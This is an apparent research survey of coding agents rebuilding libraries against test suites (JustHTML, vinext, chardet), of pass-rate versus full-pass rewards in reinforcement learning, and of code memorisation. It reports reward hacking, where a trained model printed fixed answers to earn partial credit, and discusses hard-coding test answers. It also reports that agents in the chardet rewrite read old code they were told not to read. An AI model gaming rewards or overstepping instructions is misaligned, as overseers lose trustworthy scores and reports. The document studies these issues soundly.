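The project took a couple of months of spare time. The agent's first attempt passed less than 1 percent of the tests. After many repairs it passed about 30 percent, and Stenström then had the agent reorganize the code so that each kind of tag had its own handler. The parser eventually passed every test, but it was three times slower than html5lib, which was already considered slow. Stenström discarded the code and started again, telling the agent to consult the source code of html5ever, a fast parser written in Rust. The second version also passed under 1 percent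 of the tests at first and eventually passed all of them, more than 8,500, while html5lib passes 88 percent.

The agent wrote all the code, and Stenström reviewed each commit, made the main design decisions and rejected bad ones. One of his decisions was to start over, even though the slow parser already passed the whole suite. An agent guided only by the tests would have had no reason to continue.

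Stenström also noticed that large parts of the code never ran during the tests, and had the agent delete them. This shrank the tree builder from 786 lines to 453 and made the parser faster. Deleting such code is safe only if the tests cover everything that matters. Stenström believed they did but later worried about it, so the agent wrote a program that generated broken web pages at random. The program crashed the parser at first, but after repairs the parser got through 3 million such pages without crashing. A parser can still build the wrong tree without crashing, so comparing its trees with html5ever's on the same pages would have been a stronger check.

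### A port to JavaScript in an evening

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, then had an agent translate JustHTML into JavaScript, giving it both the Python library and the tests (Willison, 2025, *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*). The agent first wrote a plan, and Willison added an early milestone of parsing one simple, valid page. Once that worked, he told the agent to do the rest and went out while it worked.

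The project took about four hours and eight prompts, one of which was "Keep going" after the agent had used up its allowance. At standard prices the tokens would have cost $29.41, though a $20 monthly subscription covered them. The agent wrote 9,000 lines of code. Its final tally adds up to 8,892 passes and 13 skipped tests, though Willison puts the number of passing tests at 9,200. The skipped tests appear to need a browser with scripting turned on. The port passed every test the agent ran, or 99.9 percent of the full suite.

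Stenström's finished library had already settled the design and showed how to handle every hard case, and Willison mentions reviewing the plan but not the code. These times therefore don't show that Willison's agent was hundreds of times more productive.

Other programmers soon had agents write versions in OCaml and Swift against the same tests. In *swift-justhtml*, Willison (2025) reports a speed comparison by Kyle Howells, who made the Swift version. Html5ever took 303 milliseconds to parse the test pages, the JavaScript port took 1,035, the Swift version took 1,313, and JustHTML took 4,189, about 14 times as long as html5ever.

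### vinext, a week's work on a large framework

Next.js is the most popular framework for building websites with React, a library for user interfaces. Its main developer, Vercel, also sells hosting for these sites. A competitor, Cloudflare, wanted the sites to run easily on its own servers, but Next.js produces files in an undocumented format that suits Vercel's servers. So in February 2026, Cloudflare engineering manager Steve Faulkner had agents write vinext, a new implementation of the Next.js API on top of the widely used build tool Vite.

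Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the project's more than 800 agent sessions cost about $1,100 in total. Cloudflare had tried to rebuild Next.js once before and failed. Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, then assigned one small task at a time. The agent wrote the code and tests for each task and revised the code if tests failed. Other agents reviewed the changes. The agent sometimes confidently wrote code that did not match what Next.js does, and Faulkner had to correct its course regularly.

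At its announcement, vinext had over 1,700 unit tests and 380 tests that operate a real browser. Some of these, though Faulkner does not say how many, came directly from the Next.js test suite and from OpenNext, an earlier project for running Next.js sites on other companies' servers. The announcement also says that vinext covers 94 percent of the Next.js API, but that figure counts the features that exist, whether or not they work correctly. The announcement gives no pass rate on the original test suite, so the result is hard to compare with any benchmark score. The tests that the agents wrote themselves may also reflect the agents' misunderstandings of Next.js.

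Faulkner says the model's prior knowledge is one reason the rebuild succeeded, since documentation and tutorials for Next.js are "all over the training data". Benchmark designers treat such knowledge as contamination, but a company that needs working software has no reason to avoid it. Faulkner also watched the agent read Next.js's internal code to track down bugs.

Gergely, in *The Pulse*, estimates that AI made the rewrite at least 100 times faster, and compares vinext's 67,000 lines of code with about 194,000 in the core of Next.js. But Gergely criticizes Cloudflare for announcing that customers already ran vinext in production. Cloudflare named only one customer, which was using vinext on a beta version of a US government site, and later in the announcement called vinext experimental.

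The public Next.js tests helped a competitor copy the product. Gergely suggests that companies might respond by keeping their tests private, as the developers of the database SQLite already do with their most thorough suite. If many companies did this, future rebuilds and benchmarks would lack the kind of tests that made these projects practical.

### Faults that the tests did not look for

Within days of the announcement, security researchers found serious faults. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) describes a scan by an AI security tool that produced 45 findings. A researcher confirmed 24 by hand and considered four critical. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, posting as rauchg, reported seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical, and some of these overlapped with Hacktron's. Hacktron sells the scanner and Vercel competes with Cloudflare, so both had something to gain from reporting faults,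 but Cloudflare did fix the problems.

One of the faults involved the cache, which stores answers so that the server need not compute them again. This simplified Python version shows how such a fault can pass a test:

```python
cache = {}

def profile_page(address, user):
    if address not in cache:
        cache[address] = f"Profile of {user}"
    return cache[address]

def test_profile_page():
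    assert profile_page("/profile", "Ana") == "Profile of Ana"
```

The test passes, but if Ben opens the same address next, he gets Ana's profile. Next.js avoids this with a rule that requests carrying login details skip the shared cache. According to Hacktron, this rule came from problems on real websites and was in neither the documentation nor the tests. An agent working only from those two sources could not have found it.

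Another fault mixed up data from different users when their requests arrived at the same time, but the tests sent only one request at a time. In a third case, two parts of vinext, each correct by itself, interpreted the same web address differently, so a visitor could get past a login check. Code with all three faults could still have passed every test in a suite like this, so partial credit would not have revealed them either.

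These findings do not show that agents write less secure code than people. Hacktron says that first versions by human programmers are just as fragile, and the original, Next.js, also has faults. According to a November security post by Next.js (2026), it had 51 security advisories in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 70 percent of the faults were in code at least a year old. AI tools have made such faults much easier to find. A rebuild can also avoid some of the original's faults. When researchers disclosed a group of vulnerabilities in Next.js and React in May, Cloudflare stated in *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) that the latest version of vinext had none of them.

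Gergely's factor of 100 covers only the first week of work on vinext, and turning the prototype into a finished product took far longer. IT Writing's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1* puts the first beta about 20 weeks after the announcement. The beta still could not pre-render static pages, as Next.js can, and Next.js was faster from a cold start. Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) declared version 1.0 ready for production on September 28, seven months after the announcement.

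### chardet's rewrite and its new license

Willison wondered whether the JavaScript port infringed the copyright of the libraries it was based on. The same question led to a public dispute over chardet. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same license. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), the license kept chardet out of the standard library that comes with Python, and Blanchard said in 2021 that there was no way to change the license.

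In early March 2026, Blanchard released chardet version 7, which Claude had written in five days under Blanchard's direction. It kept the name and API but used the MIT license, which allows almost any use, including in closed-source software. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard reports that version 7 is 41 times faster and more accurate than the previous version. Chardet is one of the 16 libraries in Commit0's lite set.

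Pilgrim, who had left public internet life in 2011, objected within days. He argued that Blanchard had no right to change the license, because modified LGPL code has to stay under the LGPL. In his view, calling it a complete rewrite made no difference, since the people responsible had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and using an AI model gave them no additional rights.

The usual way to avoid this objection is a clean-room rebuild. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes the new code from it. Compaq rebuilt the BIOS of IBM's personal computer this way in 1982. Blanchard concedes that the chardet rewrite was not a clean-room rebuild, but argues that separating the teams is only a means of making sure the new code is independent, and that one can check the code directly.

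### How independent the new code is

Blanchard's main evidence is that the design changed. The old versions ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping its own running score. Version 7 passes the text through twelve steps in order, each of which either identifies the encoding or narrows down the candidates. Blanchard also compared versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names:

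| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The maximum is more informative than the average. Version 6 has a low average because Blanchard added a lot of new material, but its detection code was unchanged, and Blanchard agrees that it had to stay under the LGPL. Version 7 is low on both measures, and its matches with version 6 are trivial, such as lines that import other files. A second tool found some overlap that was more substantial, including a table of equivalent encodings, which Blanchard regards as facts that any such library would need.

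Corbet points out that low similarity does not settle whether a rewrite is a derived work. If an AI model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different language, the two texts would have little in common, but most people would still call the result a derived work. This is a good objection to relying on the JPlag figures alone. It is a weaker objection to treating the change of design as evidence of independence, because a translation would normally keep the original's structure.

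The record of how Claude worked is less favorable to Blanchard. Claude's instructions were to start from an empty folder and not to look at the old code. According to Blanchard's summary, Claude's helper agents read old code anyway in three sessions, but the detailed log shows that Claude read old files in five. In three of those five, Blanchard had asked for the files and had written or compiled them almost entirely alone. In the most serious case, helper agents chose on their own to read a central file of 567 lines, 32 of them Pilgrim's. Claude had finished the detection code two days earlier and was working on compatibility with the old API.

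Claude also knew the old code from training. When Blanchard asked it to describe chardet's design from memory, it explained in detail the main components and how they worked together, but it got a formula wrong, left out several detectors and invented names for things that have none in the code. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can recall a library's design without reproducing its text. Version 7 has a different design, so the rewrite also shows that a model can remember a design and still build something else. But Blanchard had asked for a new design and forbidden copying, and benchmark agents do not usually get both instructions.

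Opinions on the legal question differ. The Build's *You never actually own a project, you merely look after it* sides with Pilgrim. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7 to use that license. In a comment quoted in Willison's *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (2026), Fontana notes that nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one, but Fontana would probably not have chosen the MIT license. Blanchard cites court decisions that allowed rebuilds with much more copying, but acknowledges that none of them involved AI.

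Part of the anger was about reusing the name chardet. Corbet thinks the same code would have drawn much less attention as a new library. Blanchard agrees, but he kept the name so that the projects behind chardet's 130 million monthly downloads would get the faster version with their next update. Those projects also got its faults automatically, and some errors in the compatibility code took weeks to fix.

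Blanchard did not go back to the LGPL. The project later moved from the MIT license to 0BSD, which places practically no conditions on users. Blanchard chose 0BSD to avoid the question of whether anyone can hold copyright in code that an AI model wrote.

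## What a partial pass rate is worth as a score and as a reward

As JustHTML went from passing almost no tests to passing all of them, its pass rate recorded each step, but a score that counts only a full pass would have stayed at zero until the last one. Researchers can use either score to compare agents or to reward a model in reinforcement learning. The choice matters more in training, because a model trained on a flawed score can learn to exploit the flaws.

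### How far the two scores differ

For one rebuild and one test suite, the two scores are:

```text
pass rate = tests passed / all tests
full pass = 1 if pass rate = 1, otherwise 0
```

Suppose a library has 500 behaviors with one test each, and an agent gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the rest. The expected pass rate equals that probability. The chance of a full pass is the probability multiplied by itself 500 times:

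| Chance of getting each behavior right | Expected pass rate | Chance of a full pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 99% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 95% |

Raising the pass rate from 99 to 99.9 percent is a small change, but it makes a full pass about 90 times as likely. An agent that goes from 50 to 90 percent has improved a lot, but its chance of a full pass is still practically zero. The pass rate is therefore the more informative score for weak agents, and the number of full passes is more informative for strong ones.

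Real tests are correlated, because many of them depend on the same code. Suppose the 500 tests form 25 groups of 20, and the tests in each group always pass or fail together. If each test still has a 99 percent chance of passing, the expected pass rate stays the same, but the chance of passing all 500 rises from 0.7 percent with independent tests to 78 percent. The pass rate also varies more from one attempt to the next, because a single mistake now makes 20 tests fail.

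The number of projects an agent completes depends on how its failed tests are distributed, as well as on its average pass rate. GPT-6 Astra in Codex had an average pass rate of 99.8 percent on Zero2Repo and completed 15 of 17 projects, with all its failed tests in the other two. If the failures had been independent, with about 300 tests per project, it would have completed only about half of the projects.

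### Why partial credit helps training

In the kind of reinforcement learning now common for code, a model makes a group of attempts at each task. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average, and less likely if it is below. Here are eight attempts at one library:

| Pass rate | Full-pass reward | Partial credit, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | −0.205 |
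| 0.70 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.075 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −0.025 |
| 0.88 | 0 | +0.055 |
| 0.91 | 0 | +0.085 |
| 0.95 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 0.99 | 0 | +0.165 |

If only a full pass is rewarded, all eight attempts get zero. None differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from them, even though each may have taken hours. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.825 and the best attempt is 0.165 above it, so the model learns to work more like it did in that attempt.

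How often a full-pass reward is useless depends on the model. In *From Repositories to Training Environments*, Qwen3.8-Max fully rebuilt 13.4 percent of the projects in the most demanding fifth of the collection. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, about two thirds of its groups of eight attempts would contain a full pass. The true share is probably lower, because successes tend to concentrate on the easier projects. Under the same assumption, a weaker model that succeeds 1 percent of the time would get a full pass in only 8 percent of its groups.

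A popular training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That is 0.121 here, so the best attempt gets a value of 1.36. This keeps the training signal at a similar strength across tasks, but it can magnify trivial differences. If seven attempts pass 490 of 500 tests and the eighth passes 491, the eighth gets 2.65, nearly twice the value of the best attempt in the table.

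### When a higher pass rate does not mean a better rebuild

Commit0's portalocker task, where the missing function `lock` makes the whole suite fail, shows how much can depend on one name. Python runs this line whenever a program imports the library:

```python
lock = portalocker.lock
```

Before running the tests, pytest loads the suite's settings file, which imports portalocker. Without `lock`, that import fails, pytest cannot run any tests, and the rebuild scores zero out of 36. An agent that wrote every other function correctly would get the same score as one that wrote nothing. Adding `lock` to the otherwise correct rebuild could then make many tests pass at once.

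Claude 3.5 Sonnet's version of portalocker passed 15 tests in the first draft, only 1 test after static analysis, and 15 again after test feedback. Zhao and colleagues do not explain why, but an error in code that most of the tests rely on would produce this pattern.

When a test suite covers a library unevenly, partial credit can also train a model to prefer a less complete rebuild. Suppose 300 of a library's 500 tests exercise one easy function. An agent that writes only that function scores 60 percent, while one that writes everything else correctly scores 40 percent.

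Removing duplicate tests, as Vetto does, only partly helps, because 300 tests of one function may all check different things. Some tests also pass programs that do almost nothing, as ProgramBench's dummy program showed.

An agent can also pass visible tests by hard-coding the answer to each one, like the version of `slugify` that recognizes only two titles. Under partial credit, each hard-coded answer increases the reward, so the model can learn this habit gradually. An agent can also earn a full-pass reward this way, but only after it has hard-coded the answers to all the tests.

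*Agnostics* (2025), a study of training models to program in less common languages, describes a model that exploited partial credit. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3 4B, to solve contest problems in Lua. A correct program earned 1, and a program that ran without errors but printed a wrong answer earned 0.2. The model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed answer such as 0.

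The resulting models did worse on Lua problems than the same model trained on Fortran. This reward was cruder than a pass rate, since a program could earn it without passing any test. A pass rate has a similar weakness, because a program that always returns the same answer still earns some reward wherever that answer passes some of the tests.

### Reinforcement learning on contest problems

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards directly. They trained three small models on 3,521 programming contest problems and tested them on 403 others, changing only the reward. They also repeated one comparison with RLOO, a method that compares each attempt with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the share of test problems the models solved in one attempt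 and within 16 attempts:

| Model and method | One attempt, full-pass reward | One attempt, partial credit | 16 attempts, full-pass reward | 16 attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

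In the first of these comparisons, the model learned faster at first with partial credit, but the advantage disappeared. By the end, models trained with the full-pass reward were about 2 points ahead within 16 attempts in all four comparisons. The two versions of the DeepSeek model trained with GRPO had the same result, solved or unsolved, on 97 percent of the training problems.

Partial credit produced many different rewards within a group, as its supporters expect, but a higher pass rate often did not mean a more promising program. In one problem, the program must compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A brute-force program passed 84 percent of the tests before its numbers became so large that it ran out of time. Partial credit favored it over another attempt that had a logical error and passed fewer tests but was closer to the right solution.

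To see how common this was, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which every attempt in the group had failed. They used a language model to sort the failed programs into those that needed a small fix and those that took a wrong approach. On 57 percent of the problems, partial credit encouraged at least one program with a wrong approach and discouraged at least one that needed only a small fix. Each group's combined effect barely changed the chance of producing a correct solution. The 57 percent is approximate because the labels came from a language model.

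The result may not carry over to whole libraries. A contest program normally solves one problem with one method, so a wrong method can pass most of the tests without bringing the program closer to a correct solution. In a library, another passing test often means that another function works. The models in this study could already solve some of the problems, so they could learn from a reward given only for passing every test. Both points suggest that partial credit should be more useful for libraries, but testing this would require the same comparison on library tasks.

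### Training on whole libraries and programs

There is little public evidence on training with these larger tasks. Four studies from 2026 trained models on them, all using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded runs by a stronger model. The studies used the pass rate at most to choose which runs to imitate, so their results don't show how well it works as a reward.

*DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,818 Python projects into tasks. RepoFactory, the system in *From Repositories to Training Environments*, produced 10,159 tasks. The other two studies followed ProgramBench's format, in which the agent can run the original program but not read it. *MindForge* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) collected runs on 562 programs, and *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) built tasks from 1,648.

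| Training tasks | Runs kept for training | Model | Test | Average pass rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeNovoSWE | Pass rate of at least 60 to 90%, by difficulty | Qwen3-30B-A3B | NL2Repo-Bench | 4.3% | 23.0% |
| DeNovoSWE | The same | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | NL2Repo-Bench | 23.5% | 27.1% |
| RepoFactory | Reward above 0.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | NL2Repo-Bench | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| MindForge | Any submission that compiled | Qwen3.6-27B | ProgramBench | 38.0% | 49.5% |
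| ProgramGym | Filtered by pass rate | Qwen3.8-27B | ProgramBench | 34.9% | 42.8% |

DeNovoSWE argues that keeping only full passes is too strict, because even strong agents rarely rebuild a complex library perfectly. A high fixed cut-off has a similar problem, since it discards mostly hard projects. DeNovoSWE therefore estimates each task's difficulty from its length and assessments by two language models, and requires a pass rate of 90 percent on the easiest tasks and 60 percent on the hardest.

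Adjusted cut-offs worked slightly better than a fixed one. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fixed cut-off of 95 percent led to a score of 25.0 on NL2Repo-Bench, one of 60 percent to 26.4, and the adjusted cut-offs to 27.1. Scores on a second benchmark followed the same order. But the differences are small, and a lower cut-off also keeps more runs, so some of the gain may come from having more training data.

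The choice of filter seems to matter less than other parts of the training. RepoFactory and DeNovoSWE both trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on about 11,000 runs, but RepoFactory used a looser filter and got a much larger gain. The two also used different tasks, teachers and harnesses, any of which could explain the gap. RepoFactory had an agent revise the tasks to involve more code and more connections between functions, and this alone added 5.1 points.

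Chen and colleagues kept every run in which the agent submitted its work and the code compiled. They did not filter by tests because they saw no clear threshold for success. The ProgramGym team objects that a model can then learn from programs that do the wrong thing. The concern is reasonable, but the MindForge model still gained 11.5 points, so it evidently learned something useful from imperfect examples.

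A model's average pass rate can rise without the model finishing more programs. In ProgramGym, the model's average pass rate on ProgramBench rose by 8 points after training, but the number of programs that passed at least 95 percent of their tests fell from seven to three, out of 200, and full passes fell from one to zero. These counts are too small to show that the training did harm, but there is no sign that it helped the model finish a program.

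A better harness also removed most of the benefit of training. The team built one that repeatedly compares the rebuild with the original in a separate session and sends the differences back for repair. With this harness, the untrained model scored 55.7 percent and the trained model scored 56.3 percent.

The skills transferred to other work, but very unevenly. MindForge's model gained 31 points on RepoZero's Rust tasks and 14 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, but only about 5 on each of three versions of SWE-bench. On NL2Repo-Bench, it gained 10.7 points when it could see the tests and 4.6 when it could not.

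Training on bug fixes improves library building less reliably than the reverse. *From Repositories to Training Environments* reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 23.8 percent on NL2Repo-Bench before training and between 22.6 and 25.2 percent after training on each of six collections of bug-fixing tasks. Five of the six even lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified, so this training may not have suited the model. But in the DeNovoSWE study, training on bug fixes raised the older Qwen3-30B-A3B from 4.3 to 18.3 percent. That model may have lacked basic skills that either kind of task can teach.

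### Choosing a reward

The best argument for rewarding only a full pass is that it matches the goal. A model cannot raise its reward by writing only the easy half of a library or by passing many tests for one function. The drawback is that near misses and missing submissions both receive zero, as in Zero2Repo. Yang and colleagues suggest additional rewards that separate the two cases, since an agent with a near miss needs to check its work more thoroughly and one that never submits needs to learn to finish.

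Vetto, which sells such tasks, argues for partial credit on the grounds that many separate checks can guide a model through a long task. The argument is sound as long as the tests are varied and hard to exploit.

Several proposals try to combine partial credit with a full-pass reward. One gives harder tests more weight, which would reduce the value of 300 tests of an easy function. Another starts with partial credit, when full passes are rare, and switches to a full-pass reward later. Li and colleagues tried both on contest problems. The weighted version did slightly worse than a full-pass reward. With a switch after a third of the training, the model solved 57.8 percent of the problems within 16 attempts, about the same as the 57.6 percent with a full-pass reward throughout.

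*RefineRL* (2026), a method for training models on contest problems, squares the score instead:

```text
reward = (tests passed before the first failure / all tests)²
```

Squaring the pass rate makes the last tests worth more than the first. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.11 to the reward, while going from 90 to 100 percent adds 0.19. In the group of eight attempts above, squaring would put the best attempt 0.285 above the average instead of 0.165. But GRPO's division would remove most of that increase, so the final value would rise only from 1.36 to 1.45.

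Scoring a rebuilt library by how many tests it passes before its first failure makes little sense, because a library's tests don't run from easy to hard as contest tests often do. A rebuild that failed the first of 500 tests would score zero even if it passed the other 499.

The two-stage version looks most promising for whole libraries if the reward tests are hidden and no single function dominates them. This is a guess based on the contest results and the arithmetic, and it needs testing on actual libraries.

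### Whether other programmers can use the library

Even a perfect pass rate doesn't show whether a library is pleasant to work with. In most rebuilding benchmarks, the specification fixes the names and inputs of the functions, so the agent never has to design them. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LibraryDesignBench, a benchmark that leaves this design to the agent. It gives the agent a list of capabilities and a few example uses, then has three less capable agents write programs with the finished library.

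The benchmark has 15 library tasks in four languages and 242 programming problems. For each program, the score is:

```text
score = (share of tests passed)² × simplicity
```

The simplicity score compares a program's length and complexity with those of an expert's solution that uses an established library. A program as simple as the expert's gets 1, and one twice as long and complex gets 0.5. The overall score multiplies simplicity by the square of the pass rate, which gives correctness more weight. A program that is as simple as the expert's but passes only 80 percent of its tests scores 0.64, while one that passes every test but is one and a half times as long and complex scores 0.67.

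The pass rates turned out to be almost useless for comparing the libraries. They ranged from 84.1 to 86.6 percent, and agents without any library reached 86.4. The difference was in how much code the agents had to write:

| Library | Tests passed | Simplicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | 48.9 |
| Established, written by people | 85.4% | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| By GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 58.7 | 45.1 |
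| None | 86.4% | 46.3 | 34.4 |
| By DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 | 31.2 |

When a library was poor, agents wrote the missing parts themselves. Agents given DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries produced more complicated programs than agents given no library.

Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 programs that were longer than the expert's and failed some tests. In 64 percent of cases, the main reason for the extra code was that the library was too rigid or awkward to use. A missing feature was the main reason in only 14 percent. Tests of the library's own functions would catch many missing features but few awkward designs.

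The measure also has limits, because short programs are not always easy to maintain and a library could score well by offering a ready-made function for each likely problem. Claude Opus 5.5's good result is also weaker evidence of original design than it seems, since the agents reproduced the main ideas of the established library on 11 of the 15 tasks.

### Whether the agent can test its own work

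Rebuilding benchmarks also don't test whether an agent can define success, because someone else has already written the tests that determine its score. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measures this skill on 165 of the ProgramBench programs. The agent gets a detailed specification and has to write a complete test suite. For each program, the team then runs the suite on an average of 74 faulty copies of the original, each of which breaks one requirement.

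They also had the same models write programs from the same specifications:

| Model | Faulty copies caught | Agent's tests that the original passes | Original tests that the agent's program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
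| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the agents' tests were correct, but they were too few or too simple. In one example, a command had to accept several files, and the faulty copy ignored all but the first. Claude's test caught the fault because it used two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol's test used only one and missed it. Sol's suites were about 80 percent smaller than the reference suites, which helps explain its low score. Letting agents run the original program did not help, so the difficulty is mostly in thinking of what to test.

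Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. This is a little too strong, because the two percentages measure different things. The faults are deliberately narrow, and 73 percent of them cause exactly one reference test to fail. A program that passes 92 percent of a suite still fails many tests, and even a mediocre set of tests might find most of those failures. The team also derived the specifications from the reference tests and repeatedly clarified them, which makes those tests easier to pass.

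The result still matters for training on software that does not exist yet, which has no existing test suite to borrow. If the reward came from the agent's own tests, even tests written by Claude Opus 5 would miss nearly half of the faults of this kind.

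## How much of a rebuild is remembered code

A rebuild passes the same tests whether the agent worked out the code or remembered it from training. Researchers have looked for recall by comparing the text and behavior of functions, requiring a different programming language, and having agents rebuild less familiar software. These checks detect different kinds of recall, and some kinds distort results much more than others.

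### Text, logic and general knowledge

Suppose the developers of `slugify` had also decided to cut every result off at 47 characters, without mentioning it in the documentation:

```python
def slugify(title):
    """Turn a title into the form used in web addresses."""
    return "-".join(title.lower().split())[:47]
```

A model that remembers the text would write the same `return` line again. A model that remembers only the logic might write this instead:

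```python
def slugify(text):
    result = ""
    for word in text.split():
        result += "-" + word.lower()
    return result[1:48]
```

The two versions share little text but behave identically. Even the number differs, because this version has to skip an extra hyphen at the start.

Such functions usually produce lowercase words joined by hyphens, so a model could write that part from general knowledge. It might also add a length limit, but it would have no reason to choose 47. Arbitrary details like this are the best evidence of recall, since any competent programmer could have written the rest without seeing the original. But they are evidence only if the agent couldn't have found them another way. In ProgramBench, for example, an agent could discover the limit by running the original on a long title.

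Recall is no problem for a company that only wants working software, as vinext showed. But remembered text and remembered logic both inflate a score used to predict how an agent will do on software that nobody has written yet, because the agent will have neither to draw on. General knowledge mostly carries over, since a model that knows how parsers work can use that knowledge to write a parser for a new format. It will help less in a field with few existing examples, so good scores on template engines and configuration parsers may still overstate how well an agent will do on unusual software.

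In a copyright dispute like the one over chardet, remembered text is the most serious problem, and general knowledge is usually harmless. Remembered logic is harder to judge, and the similarity figures for chardet 7 mostly measure text. In reinforcement learning, rewarding recall trains a model to rely on its memory, so the improvement may disappear on unfamiliar projects.

### Comparing the text in Commit0

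Zhao and colleagues compared each public function that Claude had written with the original function of the same name by counting shared 10-grams, which are sequences of ten consecutive tokens. The functions were either full copies or very different from the original, and short functions were copied more often. Because the overall pass rate was so low, the team concluded that memorization was not a major factor.

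That argument was reasonable for the models of 2024, which passed too few tests for recall to have contributed much, but it doesn't apply to the models that have since rebuilt 12 of the 16 lite libraries. Even in 2024, a low pass rate didn't show whether a model had remembered the code that passed. A model that remembered a fifth of the functions and failed at the rest would have scored low, even though its whole score came from recall.

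The 10-gram comparison can also miss obvious copies. Suppose this line is the whole body of a function:

```python
return "-".join(title.split(" "))
```

The line has 12 tokens, counting each name, quoted string and punctuation mark as one, so it contains three 10-grams (tokens 1 to 10, 2 to 11 and 3 to 12). The sixth token, `title`, is in all three. If a model copies the line but writes `text` instead of `title`, the 10-gram overlap falls from 100 percent to zero.

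A single change affects the overlap less in longer functions. A function of 200 tokens has 191 10-grams, and changing one token alters at most ten of them. But renaming a variable changes every occurrence, and if the variable appears in every stretch of ten tokens, the overlap is again zero. The sharp division that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore come partly from their measure, and some of the "very different" functions could be copies with renamed variables.

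Skill can also look like recall in this comparison. The Commit0 skeleton already gives the function's name, inputs and docstring, and many short functions have one obvious body, such as a line that returns a stored value. Two programmers working independently would often write the same thing, which could explain some of the extra matches among short functions.

### Comparing behavior before and after training

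Meeus and colleagues looked for remembered logic by running functions instead of comparing their text. Similar behavior alone is weak evidence of remembered code, because a skilled programmer can write a function that does the same thing as the original. In a rebuilding benchmark it is no evidence, since every correct rebuild behaves like the original.

The counterfactual method checks each result against an earlier version of the same model, from before a late stage of training that included the function. This approximates the ideal comparison, which would use a second model trained on the same data without that one function. Training such a model for each function would be far too expensive.

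In the main example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, wrote a function with a completely different structure that gave the same output as the original on 80 percent of the inputs. The earlier version's function never matched the original's output. Like the 47 in `slugify`, the city values were details that a model could hardly have guessed.

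On one set of Python functions, the later version produced near copies of 1.6 percent, and the earlier version did so for 1.2 percent. Only 0.5 percent of the functions were near copies in the later version and not in the earlier one, so the 1.6 percent figure probably overstates the rate of memorization.

Meeus and colleagues found remembered logic in 0.3 to 3.4 percent of functions, not counting near copies. Text comparison would have missed most of the recall they detected. For OLMo-3-32B, it failed to flag 92.2 percent of the functions that the behavioral test flagged, and 66.9 percent of the functions it did flag behaved differently from the original. Many of those shared only routine code or documentation with the original. Commit0's text comparison could also miss remembered code or flag code that was not remembered.

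At these rates, recall would explain very little of a complete rebuild. In a library with 250 functions, 3.4 percent is between eight and nine. But a strong agent rebuilding a famous library could remember a much larger share, for several reasons:

- OLMo-3-32B memorized 20 to 70 percent more than the 7B version of the same model, and the models that lead the rebuilding benchmarks are probably much larger than either.
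- Python functions whose logic the model reproduced had an average of 83 close variants in the training data, compared with 14 for functions that it did not reproduce. Popular code, as noted earlier, probably has many.
- Each model made one attempt, from the function's first line and a short stretch of the code before it, without the docstring. A rebuilding agent has documentation and many attempts, and any of these might help it recall more.

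The rate was 3.4 percent for Rust and C and about half that for Go and Java, so recall may matter somewhat more for ProgramBench's Rust and C programs than for its Go programs.

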